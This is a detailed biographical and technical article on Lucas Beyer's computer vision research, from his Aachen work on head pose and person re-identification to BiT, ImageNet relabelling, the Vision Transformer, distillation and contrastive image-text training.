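# Lucas Beyer: his career and main works, from RWTH Aachen to Google, OpenAI and Meta

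## Studies and doctorate at RWTH Aachen, 2006 to 2018

Lucas Beyer is a researcher in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with extracting information from images. He works in Zürich, has been at Meta since June 2025, and is best known as a co-author of the Vision Transformer, a 2020 design for image recognition. His online CV lists over 50 papers and more than 50,000 citations as of June 2024 (Beyer, 2024). His career illustrates the recent history of the field. He began with small networks, each meant for one job on a robot, and went on to work on large general ones at Google, OpenAI and Meta.

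Beyer, a French and German citizen born in 1988, grew up in Belgium and enrolled in 2006 at RWTH Aachen University, a technical university just across the German border. He studied Computational Engineering Science and finished in July 2012 with a diploma, the older German equivalent of a master's degree. His diploma thesis was on genome-wide association studies, which check a very large number of genetic variants for a statistical link with some trait. Each check is a small least-squares calculation, and graphics processors are good at doing many of those at once, but the data far exceed their memory. Much of the work was therefore in loading data from disk fast enough to keep the processors busy. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp lists a 2013 paper on this work with the Aachen professor Paolo Bientinesi.

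Bientinesi also supervised Beyer's first attempt at a doctorate, which began in November 2012. The project concerned density functional theory, a method for calculating how electrons behave in a material. It aimed to produce a program that physicists could try out on a laptop and then run on a supercomputer with little or no change. Beyer gave it up after about half a year because "quantum physics weren't fun to me", according to a mirrored copy of his homepage.

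In June 2013 he started again, under Bastian Leibe at the university's Visual Computing Institute, studying how a mobile robot can see the people around it. The robots came from two projects funded by the European Union. SPENCER aimed to build a robot that guides passengers through busy airports, and STRANDS aimed to build service robots that run for long periods in everyday buildings, for security work and elderly care. These robots have to find people, tell them apart and judge where their attention lies. *Deep Visual Human Sensing with Application in Robotics* (Beyer, 2021), the summary of his thesis talk, describes work on each of these tasks and on the difficulty of running all the components together on one robot.

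The pieces were neural networks, which are long formulas with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function (such as turning negative values into zero) and passes the results on. A training program sets the weights. It runs an example through the network, computes the loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Beyer's Aachen papers mostly use the convolutional network, which processes an image by sliding small learned filters over it and was the standard design for vision until about 2020.

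### Biternion Nets

The direction of a person's head is a useful hint of what they are about to do. In *Biternion Nets*, Beyer, Hermans and Leibe (2015) aimed to estimate this direction over the full circle, including for people who face away from the camera.

If a network outputs a person's direction as a single number in degrees, the absolute difference from the true angle is a poor loss, because 0° and 360° are the same direction. Suppose the person faces 0° and the network outputs 359°. The answer is off by one degree, but the loss is 359, and training pushes the output down through 180°, the worst possible answer. Wrapping the difference around with a modulo operation leaves a jump in the loss, which causes problems for gradient-based training. The last layer is also poorly suited to angles, because it computes a weighted sum, which varies along a straight line and doesn't wrap around.

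The full paper, in the conference volume *Pattern Recognition* (2015), edited by Gall, Gehler and Leibe, demonstrates the damage with an experiment. On recordings of people in a meeting room, nearly all of them facing forwards, an ordinary network's estimates of the head's sideways angle were off by 5.9° on average. The researchers then added 360° to every negative angle, which doesn't change the direction it describes, and trained the same network again. The average error rose to 12.9°.

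Their repair was to have the network output two numbers, the cosine and the sine of the angle, which together mark a point on a circle of radius one. If $x$ is the list of numbers arriving at the last layer, and $W$ and $b$ are learned weights, the output is

$$f(x)=\frac{Wx+b}{\lVert Wx+b\rVert}$$

Dividing by the length puts every output on the circle, so 359° and 1° lie close together. Beyer named the resulting pair of numbers a biternion, after the quaternions used to describe rotations in computer graphics.

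The loss has to respect the circle as well. For an output $y$ and a true direction $t$, both of length one, the product $y\cdot t$ equals the cosine of the angle between them. One can simply use $1-y\cdot t$, the cosine loss. The alternative comes from the von Mises distribution, roughly the bell curve's counterpart on a circle:

$$C(y,t)=1-e^{\kappa(y\cdot t-1)}$$

The constant $\kappa$ controls how soon the penalty levels off as errors grow. With $\kappa=1$ and a true angle of 0°, the penalty is about 0.00015 for an output of 359° and about 0.86 for an output of 180°.

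The test used pictures of pedestrians in a shopping district, with 7,920 heads for training and 774 heads of other people for testing. The naive network was wrong by 38.9° on average. Changing only the loss to the von Mises form reduced the error to 29.4°, changing only the output to a biternion (with the cosine loss) reduced it to 21.6°, and making both changes reduced it to 20.8°. The two-number biternion output accounted for most of the improvement, and the von Mises loss added little to it. An earlier method by Benfold and Reid had reached 25.6° on the same pictures, but Beyer and his co-authors call that comparison unfair because the earlier system was trained on all the people and their walking directions.

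The method was practical because it tolerated crude labels such as "front" and "left", which are much easier to collect than exact head angles. When the researchers rounded the training angles to eight directions, the biternion network with the von Mises loss had an error of 21.3° against the exact angles, hardly worse than with exact labels, while the naive network had an error of 40.6°. A classifier that picked one of the eight directions and then interpolated between neighbours managed 22.6°, but its predictions clustered in a way that the true angles did not. The team also used a smartphone to film 24 people turning on the spot in the lab. One person cropped and labelled all the images in two and a half hours, and the trained network smoothly followed someone it had not been trained on through two full turns. This last result is a picture of a single test subject, so it is only weak evidence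 of accuracy, though it does show how convenient the method is.

Other researchers picked the idea up. Prokudin, Gehler and Nowozin (2018), in *Deep Directional Statistics*, called biternion networks the state of the art on several head-pose datasets and then went after a gap in them: the network gives a direction but no hint of how sure it is. They showed that the cosine loss amounts to fitting a von Mises distribution of fixed width, and let their own network predict the width for each image, so that a blurred head gets a broad, uncertain answer. (This fits with the statement in *Biternion Nets* that the cosine and von Mises losses differ. Beyer's von Mises loss is the distribution's curve turned upside down, and the cosine loss comes from its logarithm.)

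### Near-duplicates, and a laser that finds people

The same paper also tested the network on QMUL, a set of head pictures, where it had to choose among four directions. It got 95.58% right, against 94.25% for the best earlier method. Beyer later built a small viewer that finds the training pictures most similar to a given test picture. He writes on the mirrored homepage that most test pictures had near-duplicates in the training data, because whoever divided the set had split video frames at random. Two frames a moment apart are practically the same picture, so a network that has merely memorised one will get the other right. He calls the dataset "too easy" and dates his "obsession" with finding and removing near-duplicates from this episode. The duplicates make high QMUL scores, including his own, somewhat less impressive. The pedestrian experiment is more reliable because the people in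 its test set did not appear in training.

A robot has to detect a person before it can estimate their head pose. Many robots carry a laser scanner that measures distances in a horizontal plane. It covers a wide field and is unaffected by lighting, but a person appears in its data as little more than a pair of moving legs. In *DROW*, Beyer, Hermans and Leibe (2016) trained a convolutional network to detect wheelchairs and walking frames in such data. Earlier detectors had relied on hand-designed features. They also released 464,000 scans, 24,000 of them annotated. Two years later, in *Deep Person Detection in 2D Range Data*, Beyer, Hermans and colleagues (2018) extended the detector to people on foot and reported that it beat existing methods on their enlarged dataset. In his thesis summary, Beyer stresses that the detector has no built-in assumption that a person has two visible legs, which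 matters for detecting people behind walking frames.

### In Defense of the Triplet Loss

Person re-identification is the task of recognising that pictures from different cameras show the same person. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a network produces to represent an input, with similar inputs getting similar lists. Two pictures can then be compared by measuring the distance between their embeddings.

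Most of the leading methods in 2017 did not train for that distance directly. They trained a network to name each person in the training set, or to judge whether two pictures match, and made an embedding out of the result afterwards. The triplet loss goes straight for the distance, but it had a reputation for working badly. Hermans, Beyer and Leibe (2017), in *In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification*, argued that the fault lay in how people applied it. (Hermans and Beyer contributed equally, and a coin flip settled whose name came first.) The loss is

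$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{a,p,n}\big[\,m+D(a,p)-D(a,n)\,\big]_+$$

Here $a$ is a picture of a person (the anchor), $p$ is another picture of the same person, $n$ is a picture of someone else, and $D$ is the distance between two embeddings. The bracket with the plus sign turns negative values into zero, so the loss is zero when $n$ is farther from the anchor than $p$ is by at least the margin $m$. For example, if the margin is 0.2 and the distances from the anchor are 0.5 for $p$ and 0.6 for $n$, the loss is 0.1. Once training has moved $n$ out to 0.7, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer changes the network.

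The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of pictures, and a network soon gets nearly all of them right, because people in differently coloured clothes are easy to tell apart. To keep learning, it needs hard examples. Searching the whole dataset for them is slow, and the hardest tend to be outliers, from which the network learns nothing useful.

Hermans and colleagues moved the search inside the batch, the handful of pictures that a network processes in one training step. They drew $P$ people at random and $K$ pictures of each, for instance 18 people with 4 pictures. For every picture in the batch they then took the most distant picture of the same person and the closest picture of anybody else:

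$$\mathcal{L}_{BH}=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{a=1}^{K}\Big[m+\max_{p}D(x_a^i,x_p^i)-\min_{j\neq i,\,n}D(x_a^i,x_n^j)\Big]_+$$

where $x_a^i$ is picture $a$ of person $i$. The distances inside a batch cost next to nothing to compute. And the hardest case among 72 random pictures is only moderately hard by the standard of the whole dataset, which keeps the outliers from taking over. The final version also replaces the sharp cut-off at zero with a smooth curve, $\ln(1+e^x)$, so that pictures of the same person go on drawing together and nobody has to choose a margin.

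On a validation set of 150 people, the batch method reached a mean average precision (mAP) of between 63.8 and 65.8, depending on the margin. This score measures how near the top of a ranked list the correct pictures come, with 100 as perfect. Randomly chosen triplets gave between 41 and 48. Searching the whole dataset gave 61.4 at one margin but 16.6 at another, and it increased training time from 7 hours to 20.

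The team compared two networks with rival methods. TriNet started from ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with weights already trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that was long the main test of image recognition. Training first on a large general dataset is called pretraining, and the shorter training on the target task is called fine-tuning. LuNet had a fifth as many weights and was trained from scratch. The strongest competitors were JLML, which learns by classification, and DTL, whose developers had tried both a triplet loss and a mixture of other losses. These are the scores on Market-1501, a standard set of 32,668 pictures of 1,501 people. Rank-1 is the percentage of searches in which the first picture returned is correct.

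| Network | Training | mAP | Rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriNet | triplet loss, pretrained | 69.14 | 84.92 |
| LuNet | triplet loss, from scratch | 60.71 | 81.38 |
| ResNet-50, the team's own control | classification loss | 58.06 | 78.50 |
| JLML | classification loss | 65.5 | 85.1 |
| DTL | classification and verification losses | 65.5 | 83.7 |
| DTL | triplet loss | 41.5 | 63.3 |

The paper's statement that TriNet "outperforms all current methods" is true for mAP but not for rank-1, where JLML is slightly ahead. The 3.6-point lead in mAP also overstates TriNet's advantage, because all the team's scores combine the embeddings of ten cropped and mirrored versions of each picture, which they estimate adds about 3%. The control is better evidence, because it has the same basic network and also uses several versions of each picture, and the triplet loss still scores 11 points higher. The team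 did treat the control differently in two ways. They combined its embeddings by taking the largest value at each position and rescaling, which worked better there than the plain average they used for TriNet, and they had to switch to a different optimisation method because difficult pictures kept destabilising the training. Perhaps the most important result is in the last line, where another group's triplet loss on the same kind of network scored 41.5. Hermans and colleagues could only guess at the cause of that gap, because the other group had not fully described its training.

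The 2021 survey *Deep learning-based person re-identification methods* listed the triplet loss among the most widely used losses in the field. It also described methods that combine the triplet loss with a classification loss, so the debate over which was better ended partly with researchers using both.

Beyer's later work at Google relied on pretraining, but during his doctorate he doubted its value for some tasks. In *Biternion Nets*, he and his co-authors wrote that ImageNet pretraining "makes no sense" for small, blurry pictures of heads because the filters, data and task are too different. The triplet paper was more measured, reporting that pretraining gave the best scores at full size. With pictures of only 64 by 32 pixels, however, the pretrained TriNet fell to 47.42 mAP, while LuNet, trained from scratch, still reached 57.18. Beyer and his co-authors suggested that pretrained filters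 work properly only at roughly the scale they were trained on.

### Internships and the end of the doctorate

Beyer interrupted his work in Aachen for three internships. In the summer of 2016, at Google in Los Angeles, he trained a network to determine what the people in a picture are looking at, a natural next step from his work on head pose. From August to November that year he worked at Kindred, a start-up in Toronto, on robots that learn a task from a human demonstration. He returned to Google in Los Angeles in the summer of 2017 to study FaceNet, the company's face-recognition network, which learns its embeddings with a triplet loss. He aimed to separate the information in those embeddings about a person's identity from information specific to the photograph.

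The date of Beyer's doctorate is somewhat unclear. His CV dates his doctoral studies from June 2013 to April 2018 and adds "defended with magna cum laude", but gives no date for the defence. RWTH Aachen announced his thesis talk for 3 December 2021, and dblp lists the thesis under 2022. Most likely he completed the research and much of the writing in 2018 and left the formalities for later. He joined Google Brain in Zürich in July 2018.

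## Google Brain in Zürich and the Vision Transformer, 2018 to 2021

In January 2019, six months after he joined Google Brain, Beyer published his first paper with Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, two researchers in the same group. The three later changed employers together twice. Kolesnikov is the first author of that paper and of *Big Transfer*, the group's main work on large convolutional networks, and he shares equal credit with Beyer for the Vision Transformer. Zhai is the first author of papers on learning from few labels, on scaling up the Vision Transformer, and on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). VTAB is a set of 19 varied image tasks, with 1,000 training pictures each, that the group used to test its networks.

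The selected publications in Beyer's CV include 18 papers from his time at Google. Both men are co-authors of 15 of them, and Zhai is a co-author of 17. Beyer chose the list himself, and it leans towards recent work. The fuller record in dblp also has papers without either of them, including two from 2019, one on reinforcement learning and one on learning from groups of images when only the proportion of each label is known.

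### Learning without labels

The trio began with self-supervised learning, which avoids the expense of labels by training a network on a puzzle that a program makes from the picture itself. Researchers hope that solving the puzzle requires some understanding of the content, which will then be useful for other tasks.

*Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer, 2019) compared four such puzzles. In the first, the network predicts whether a picture has been rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. In the second, it predicts how nine pieces of a picture were shuffled, and in the third, where one piece lies relative to another. The fourth trains the network to give distorted copies of the same picture similar embeddings, using the triplet loss that Beyer knew from Aachen. To evaluate each network, the researchers froze its weights and trained a linear classifier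 on its embeddings, this time with ImageNet's labels.

Most earlier work had proposed new puzzles, but Kolesnikov and colleagues kept the old ones and varied the network, using six convolutional designs in several widths. They found that the network mattered about as much as the puzzle. VGG19 and ResNet-50 score almost the same on ImageNet when trained with labels (75.0% and 75.8%). After training on rotations, the widest VGG19 reached 22.7% and the widest version of the same ResNet-50 reached 47.6%. Yet that VGG19 was the best of all the networks at identifying rotations, so accuracy on the puzzle is a poor guide for choosing a network.

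Their best result was 55.4%, against 41.0% for the best published method and 48.7% for an unpublished one. This was a big improvement, but the same type of network reached 74.4% when trained with labels.

A few months later, Zhai, Oliver and colleagues (2019), in *S4L*, wrote that "self-supervision alone is insufficient" and brought some labels back. Their network minimises two losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}+w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{puzzle}}$$

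The first term covers the pictures that have labels, the second covers all pictures, and $w$ sets the balance between them. The team kept 10% or 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 128 or 13 labelled pictures per class, and trained a ResNet-50 in different ways. The scores are top-5 accuracy, the percentage of pictures whose label is among the network's top five predictions.

| Training | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
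|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 80.43 | 48.43 |
| Rotation puzzle first, then fine-tuning on labels | 78.53 | 45.11 |
| Rotation puzzle and labels together | 83.82 | 53.37 |
| Best older method at 10% (VAT with entropy minimisation) | 83.39 | 46.96 |

The labels-only row is a strong baseline, because the team trained several thousand models to find good settings for it. Solving the puzzle first made results worse than using labels alone, while combining the two improved them. The same network still did better with all the labels, reaching 92.82. With 10% of the labels, a mixture of methods on a network four times as wide set a record of 91.23, up from 90.89. That wider network reached 94.10 just by training on all the labels.

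### Big Transfer

By December 2019 the group had moved from learning with few labels to training on very large labelled datasets. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) pretrained convolutional networks on three datasets: ImageNet, with 1.28 million images; its parent ImageNet-21k, with 14.2 million; and JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million. A program had labelled JFT-300M, and roughly 20% of its labels are wrong. The team removed images that also appear in the test sets; near-duplicates had caused Beyer trouble before.

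The network was a ResNet with 152 layers, each four times the usual width, and 928 million weights. The main technical change was to normalisation, the rescaling of numbers inside the network that keeps training stable. The usual method takes averages over the batch, which works badly when a network is so large that each chip has room for only a few images. BiT takes the averages within each image and also rescales the filters. On an ordinary ResNet-50, these changes barely affected accuracy on ImageNet (from 75.6% to 76.0%) but raised the average on VTAB from 67.72 to 70.39.

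To keep fine-tuning simple, a fixed rule set the training length from the number of examples and the image size from the original resolution, so there was no need to search for good settings on each new task. Pretrained separately on the three datasets, the largest network scored 81.30%, 85.39% and 87.54% respectively on ImageNet. The JFT version reached 76.8% with only ten labelled images per class, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet.

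Kolesnikov and colleagues found that model size, data and training time have to grow together. Someone who increased only one of the three could easily have concluded that scale doesn't work. A small ResNet-50 could do worse after pretraining on JFT-300M than on ImageNet-21k, and a larger network gained little from ImageNet alone. When the team trained on ImageNet-21k for the number of steps that is standard for ImageNet, the results were worse than with the smaller dataset, and the benefit appeared only when they trained three or ten times longer. On JFT-300M, one network seemed to have stopped improving after eight GPU-weeks, but its progress was obvious over eight GPU-months.

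### Relabelling ImageNet

The BiT team also looked at the network's remaining mistakes on ImageNet and found that human raters clearly preferred the official label to the network's answer in only 19.21% of them. If so many "mistakes" were doubtful, gains of a percentage point or less might mean very little.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, set out to measure this. Beyer led the project, and all five authors contributed equally. They found three faults in the labels. Each picture has only one label, even if it shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard. The original annotators had only confirmed or rejected one proposed label, without seeing better alternatives. Some classes are practically the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

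To relabel the 50,000 test pictures, the team used six varied models to generate candidate labels alongside the original one, about seven per picture. They kept the original label where all the models' predictions matched it. Five people judged each candidate label for the other 24,889 pictures, and a statistical method weighted their judgments by each rater's reliability. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and the team dropped the rest because they had no labels left. The team named the new labels ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), and an answer counts as correct if it matches any of a picture's labels.

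Among the weaker half of the models they tested, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with about 0.86 extra points on the new ones. Among the stronger half, the figure was only 0.51, so about half of the recent progress carried over to the new, better labels.

This is partly because models had learned patterns in how the images were labelled. Pictures in the class "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official one 29.9% of the time, whereas two strong models matched it 71.1% of the time.

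The old labels scored 90.02% against the new ones, and BiT scored 90.54%. The comparison slightly favors BiT, which was one of the six models that proposed candidate labels. But Noisy Student, a rival Google network that proposed none, scored 90.55%, so the models' lead over the old labels doesn't depend on that advantage.

The team also tried to repair training. They removed about 10% of the training pictures, those where BiT disagreed with the label, and replaced the usual loss, which makes the classes compete, with a sigmoid loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Together the changes raised a ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 78.5% on the old labels, though with ten times as much training. (A sigmoid loss returns in SigLIP, the group's later image-text model.)

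The question in the title is still open. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the same test set and judged that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that 33.3% of the pictures needed more than one label. Their corrections raise the scores of ordinary classifiers by at most 1.2% and those of multimodal language models by 5 to 6%. This fits the idea that classifiers trained on ImageNet learn its quirks and score higher because of them. They report that most researchers still use the 2012 labels.

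### How the Vision Transformer works

Until then, the group had worked with convolutional networks. Language research had moved to the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced for translation in 2017. A transformer is a network for sequences in which each item can draw information from all the others. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to images with as few changes as possible.

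Twelve people wrote the paper, and six of them share equal technical credit: Alexey Dosovitskiy, Beyer, Kolesnikov, Dirk Weissenborn, Zhai and Neil Houlsby. Dosovitskiy and Houlsby also advised the project. Cordonnier and colleagues had already run a transformer on image patches, but theirs were 2 by 2 pixels, which is practical only for small images. Dosovitskiy and colleagues acknowledge that the two models are very similar. They added larger patches and, most importantly, pretraining on a huge scale.

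The obstacle is that a transformer compares every item with every other. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, which makes about 2.5 billion pairs. The Vision Transformer (ViT) avoids this by using patches as its items:

1. **Cutting.** The picture becomes a grid of 14 by 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values, so it is a list of 768 numbers. There are now fewer than 40,000 pairs.
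2. **Projection.** The network multiplies each list by a learned matrix $E$ to get an embedding of length $D$. In the smallest standard version $D$ is also 768, which is a coincidence; in the larger ones it is 1,024 or 1,280.
3. **Position.** Attention, the step that follows, ignores order, so it could not tell a picture from a shuffled copy. The network therefore adds a learned list of numbers to each embedding, one list per position. It also puts one extra item, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

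With $x_1$ to $x_{196}$ for the patches, the sequence that enters the transformer is

$$z_0=[\,x_{\text{class}};\;x_1E;\;x_2E;\;\dots;\;x_{196}E\,]+E_{\text{pos}}$$

Before training, $E_{\text{pos}}$ contained no information about which patches were neighbours. After training, nearby patches had similar position embeddings, and the rows and columns of the grid were visible in them, so the network had learned the layout of a picture from the data.

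Next comes attention. For each item the network computes three shorter lists, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, by multiplying the item by learned matrices. The product of one item's query with another's key is a score for how relevant the second is to the first. The softmax function turns an item's scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the item then receives the weighted average of all the values:

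$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{SA}(z)=Av$$

$D_h$ is the length of the query, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a sensible range. If one of three items had scores of 2, 1 and 0, its weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The smallest standard version runs this calculation 12 times in parallel in each layer, with different matrices, and joins the results. A small two-layer network then processes each item separately. Both steps add their result to the item, so earlier information is not lost. The model repeats this process through 12 layers.

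The network classifies an image using only the class token. By the last Transformer layer, this token has gathered information from all the patches, and a classification layer turns it into one score per class.

Convolutional networks have two useful assumptions built in, that nearby pixels are related and that an object is the same wherever it appears. In the Vision Transformer, attention can connect opposite corners of an image from the first layer. Some attention heads cover most of the image in the early layers, while others stay local, somewhat like convolutional filters.

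### Vision Transformer against BiT

The team compared the Vision Transformer with BiT and Noisy Student. They measured training compute in core-days, meaning one core of Google's TPUv3 chip running for one day. The two bigger versions of the Vision Transformer, "Large" and "Huge", have 307 million and 632 million weights.

| Network | Pretraining data | ImageNet | ImageNet, ReaL labels | VTAB | Core-days |
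|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Huge | JFT-300M | 88.55 | 90.72 | 77.63 | 2,500 |
| ViT-Large | JFT-300M | 87.76 | 90.54 | 76.28 | 680 |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet-21k | 85.30 | 88.62 | 72.72 | 230 |
| BiT | JFT-300M | 87.54 | 90.54 | 76.29 | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student | ImageNet, plus JFT-300M without labels | 88.4 | 90.55 | – | 12,300 |

ViT-Huge is modestly more accurate than BiT, by one point on the old ImageNet labels and by only 0.18 points on the relabelled set, ReaL. Beyer had described this kind of shrinkage in his relabelling project. ViT-Large essentially ties with BiT on ReaL and VTAB, although Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that it outperforms BiT on all tasks.

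The saving in computing is more impressive: ViT-Huge needed roughly a quarter as much as BiT, and ViT-Large a fifteenth. The team points out that these ratios reflect the training settings as well as the design. Its controlled comparison on JFT-300M gives a better estimate of the design's own contribution. There, the Vision Transformer needed between a quarter and a half of the computing a ResNet used to reach the same performance.

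The Vision Transformer did worse than convolutional networks when pretrained on small datasets. With pretraining on ImageNet alone, BiT was ahead, and ViT-Large did worse than the smaller ViT-Base. When pretrained on a random 9 million images from JFT, a small Vision Transformer was much worse than a ResNet-50 of similar speed, but with 90 million or more it was better. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to assumptions about images that are built into convolutional networks but not transformers. A transformer has to learn that neighbouring pixels belong together, and with too few images it memorises them instead. With enough images, it can learn the relevant patterns itself and isn't tied to assumptions that may not always fit.

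Beyer and his colleagues also returned briefly to learning without labels, by hiding image patches and training the network to predict them. ViT-Base pretrained this way reached 79.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points higher than without pretraining but 4 points lower than with pretraining on labeled images.

### Less data, no attention, more scale

Three papers from the spring of 2021 tested how much of this result depended on the data, on attention and on size.

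Much of the Vision Transformer's weakness on smaller datasets, seen in 2020, could be fixed by changing how it was trained. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) studied augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures, and regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising them. With enough of both and longer training, models trained on the public ImageNet-21k dataset matched or beat those trained on JFT-300M, which has over ten times as many images. This mattered to researchers outside Google, who had no access to JFT. A year later, Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov reported in a short note (abstract on Google's page of Beyer's publications) that a plain Vision Transformer trained only on ImageNet, with standard augmentation, reached 80% accuracy in less than a day on a single eight-core TPU machine.

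In *MLP-Mixer*, Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021) kept the Vision Transformer's patches but replaced attention with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the plainest kind of neural network. Beyer is one of four authors with equal credit. In a table with one row per patch and one column per feature, one MLP works along each column, mixing information between patches, and another works along each row, mixing the features of a single patch. The survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021) describes MLP-Mixer as the pioneer of its kind and notes that two similar designs followed within days. With large datasets or modern regularisation, MLP-Mixer got competitive scores using compute comparable to that of the best models of the time. Tolstikhin and colleagues concluded that convolutions and attention are each sufficient for good performance but that neither is necessary.

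The third paper, *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021), scaled models and datasets up and down to chart how error depends on data and computation. The largest model had two billion weights and set an ImageNet record of 90.45% accuracy. With ten images per class, it reached 84.86%, compared with 76.8% for BiT a year and a half earlier.

These records have since been broken. A common objection to the Vision Transformer is that the convolutional networks it beat were outdated, and that ones with modern designs and training match it at equal compute. Beyer's own work partly supports this, since it shows that training methods can make as much difference as architecture. In 2021 he, Zhai and others trained a standard ResNet-50 to imitate a larger network and, without changing its design, raised its ImageNet accuracy to 82.8%, more than six points above its usual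 score.

One reply is that the 2020 comparison was fair for its time, since both designs had the same data and the ResNets already included BiT's improvements. A stronger reply is that equal accuracy is enough to support the 2020 paper's argument that image recognition doesn't need convolutions. A transformer also has a practical advantage, because it can use the architecture and efficient software that language researchers have already built, and it turns a picture into a sequence of embeddings that a language model can process alongside text. The Vision Transformer is now largely used this way, as the image-reading part of larger systems, including SigLIP 2 from 2025, which Beyer co-authored.

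## Vision and language at Google Brain and DeepMind, 2021 to 2024

Between 2021 and 2024, Beyer's research moved from networks that sort pictures into fixed classes to networks that connect pictures with language. In his CV of July 2024, he wrote that he was "co-leading a multimodal research effort", meaning work on models that handle both images and text. The notice of a talk that September, in TII's *AI Seminar Series* (2024), describes his job similarly. His co-leader was probably Zhai, since the two are the named leads of PaliGemma, a 2024 model with 35 authors.

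Much of the group's work runs on big_vision, a public repository for training large vision models on Google's TPU chips or on graphics processors. The code is credited to Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov and dates from April 2022. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists it as the official codebase of the Vision Transformer, MLP-Mixer and SigLIP. Anyone may reuse the code, but the team is unlikely to accept outside contributions, according to the project page, Google Research's *big vision*.

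### Cheaper networks

By 2021 the group's best networks were too expensive for most users, who mainly downloaded the smallest version of BiT. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, tried to give a small network the accuracy of a large one. In distillation, the small network (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities that the large one (the teacher) assigns to each class. The loss is

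$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_s)=\sum_i p_{t,i}\,\log\frac{p_{t,i}}{p_{s,i}}$$

where $p_{t,i}$ and $p_{s,i}$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for class $i$. It is zero when the two agree completely.

The method was already well known, and the team found out what makes it work. Both networks have to receive the same crop and distortion of each picture. Recording the teacher's outputs once saves computing, but on ImageNet a student trained that way began to overfit after 600 epochs (passes over the data). Training also has to run far longer than usual. A ResNet-50 reached 80.30% accuracy after 300 epochs and 82.31% after 9,600, close to its teacher's 83.0%. Combining two teachers produced the record of 82.8%.

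Long training alone doesn't explain this, because the same schedule with ordinary labels gave much worse results and led to overfitting. The teacher's probabilities carry so much information that a student trained only on pictures of food, with the teacher's estimate of which pet breed each one resembled, learned to recognise 37 breeds of pet with roughly 30% accuracy.

The advice to be patient may not carry over to language. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that, with plenty of text, a distilled language model ends up no better than one trained directly on the same text, and worse if the teacher is a poor match for the student. This may be because a language model can train on new text instead of repeating the same data. An image network that sees the same 1.28 million labelled pictures thousands of times will memorise them, and a teacher that gives a new prediction for each distorted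 version helps to prevent this.

*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), on which Beyer shares equal credit, showed that the usual measures of efficiency can rank the same networks in different orders. The clearest example is the standard "Base" Vision Transformer with different patch sizes. Widening the patches from 8 to 64 pixels increases the number of weights from 86.5 million to 95.3 million, but cuts the operations per picture from 78.5 billion to 0.93 billion and the running time from 7.17 to 0.11 milliseconds. Someone comparing only weights would therefore choose the 8-pixel version, which is 65 times slower. Larger patches make a shorter sequence, which reduces computation, but they need a bigger matrix to turn each patch into an embedding.

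Operation counts can also mislead, because a deep network has to run its layers one after another, whereas a chip can do much of a wide layer's work at once. Two networks with equal operation counts may therefore differ in speed. Dehghani and colleagues recommend reporting all the measures. Beyer later used the patch-size effect in FlexiViT (2023), a single Vision Transformer that works with many patch sizes, so users can trade accuracy for speed without training another network.

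### From labels to captions

All these networks could only choose from a fixed list of classes, and people had to label the training pictures. The web has billions of pictures with text attached. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN showed that a network could learn from such pairs on a large scale.

Their method, contrastive image-text training, uses one network to turn pictures into embeddings and another to do the same for captions. Training pulls the embeddings of a picture and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The trained networks can classify pictures without labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the text whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

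Beyer's group first adapted this method in LiT (locked-image tuning), which freezes a pretrained image network and trains only the text network to match it. They then changed the method's loss function.

CLIP uses a softmax loss. Suppose a batch has $n$ pairs. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of picture $i$ and $y_i$ that of its caption, both scaled to length one, so that $x_i\cdot y_j$ measures their similarity. The loss is

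$$-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for picture $i$ from all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of choosing the right picture for caption $i$. The learned number $t$ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity.

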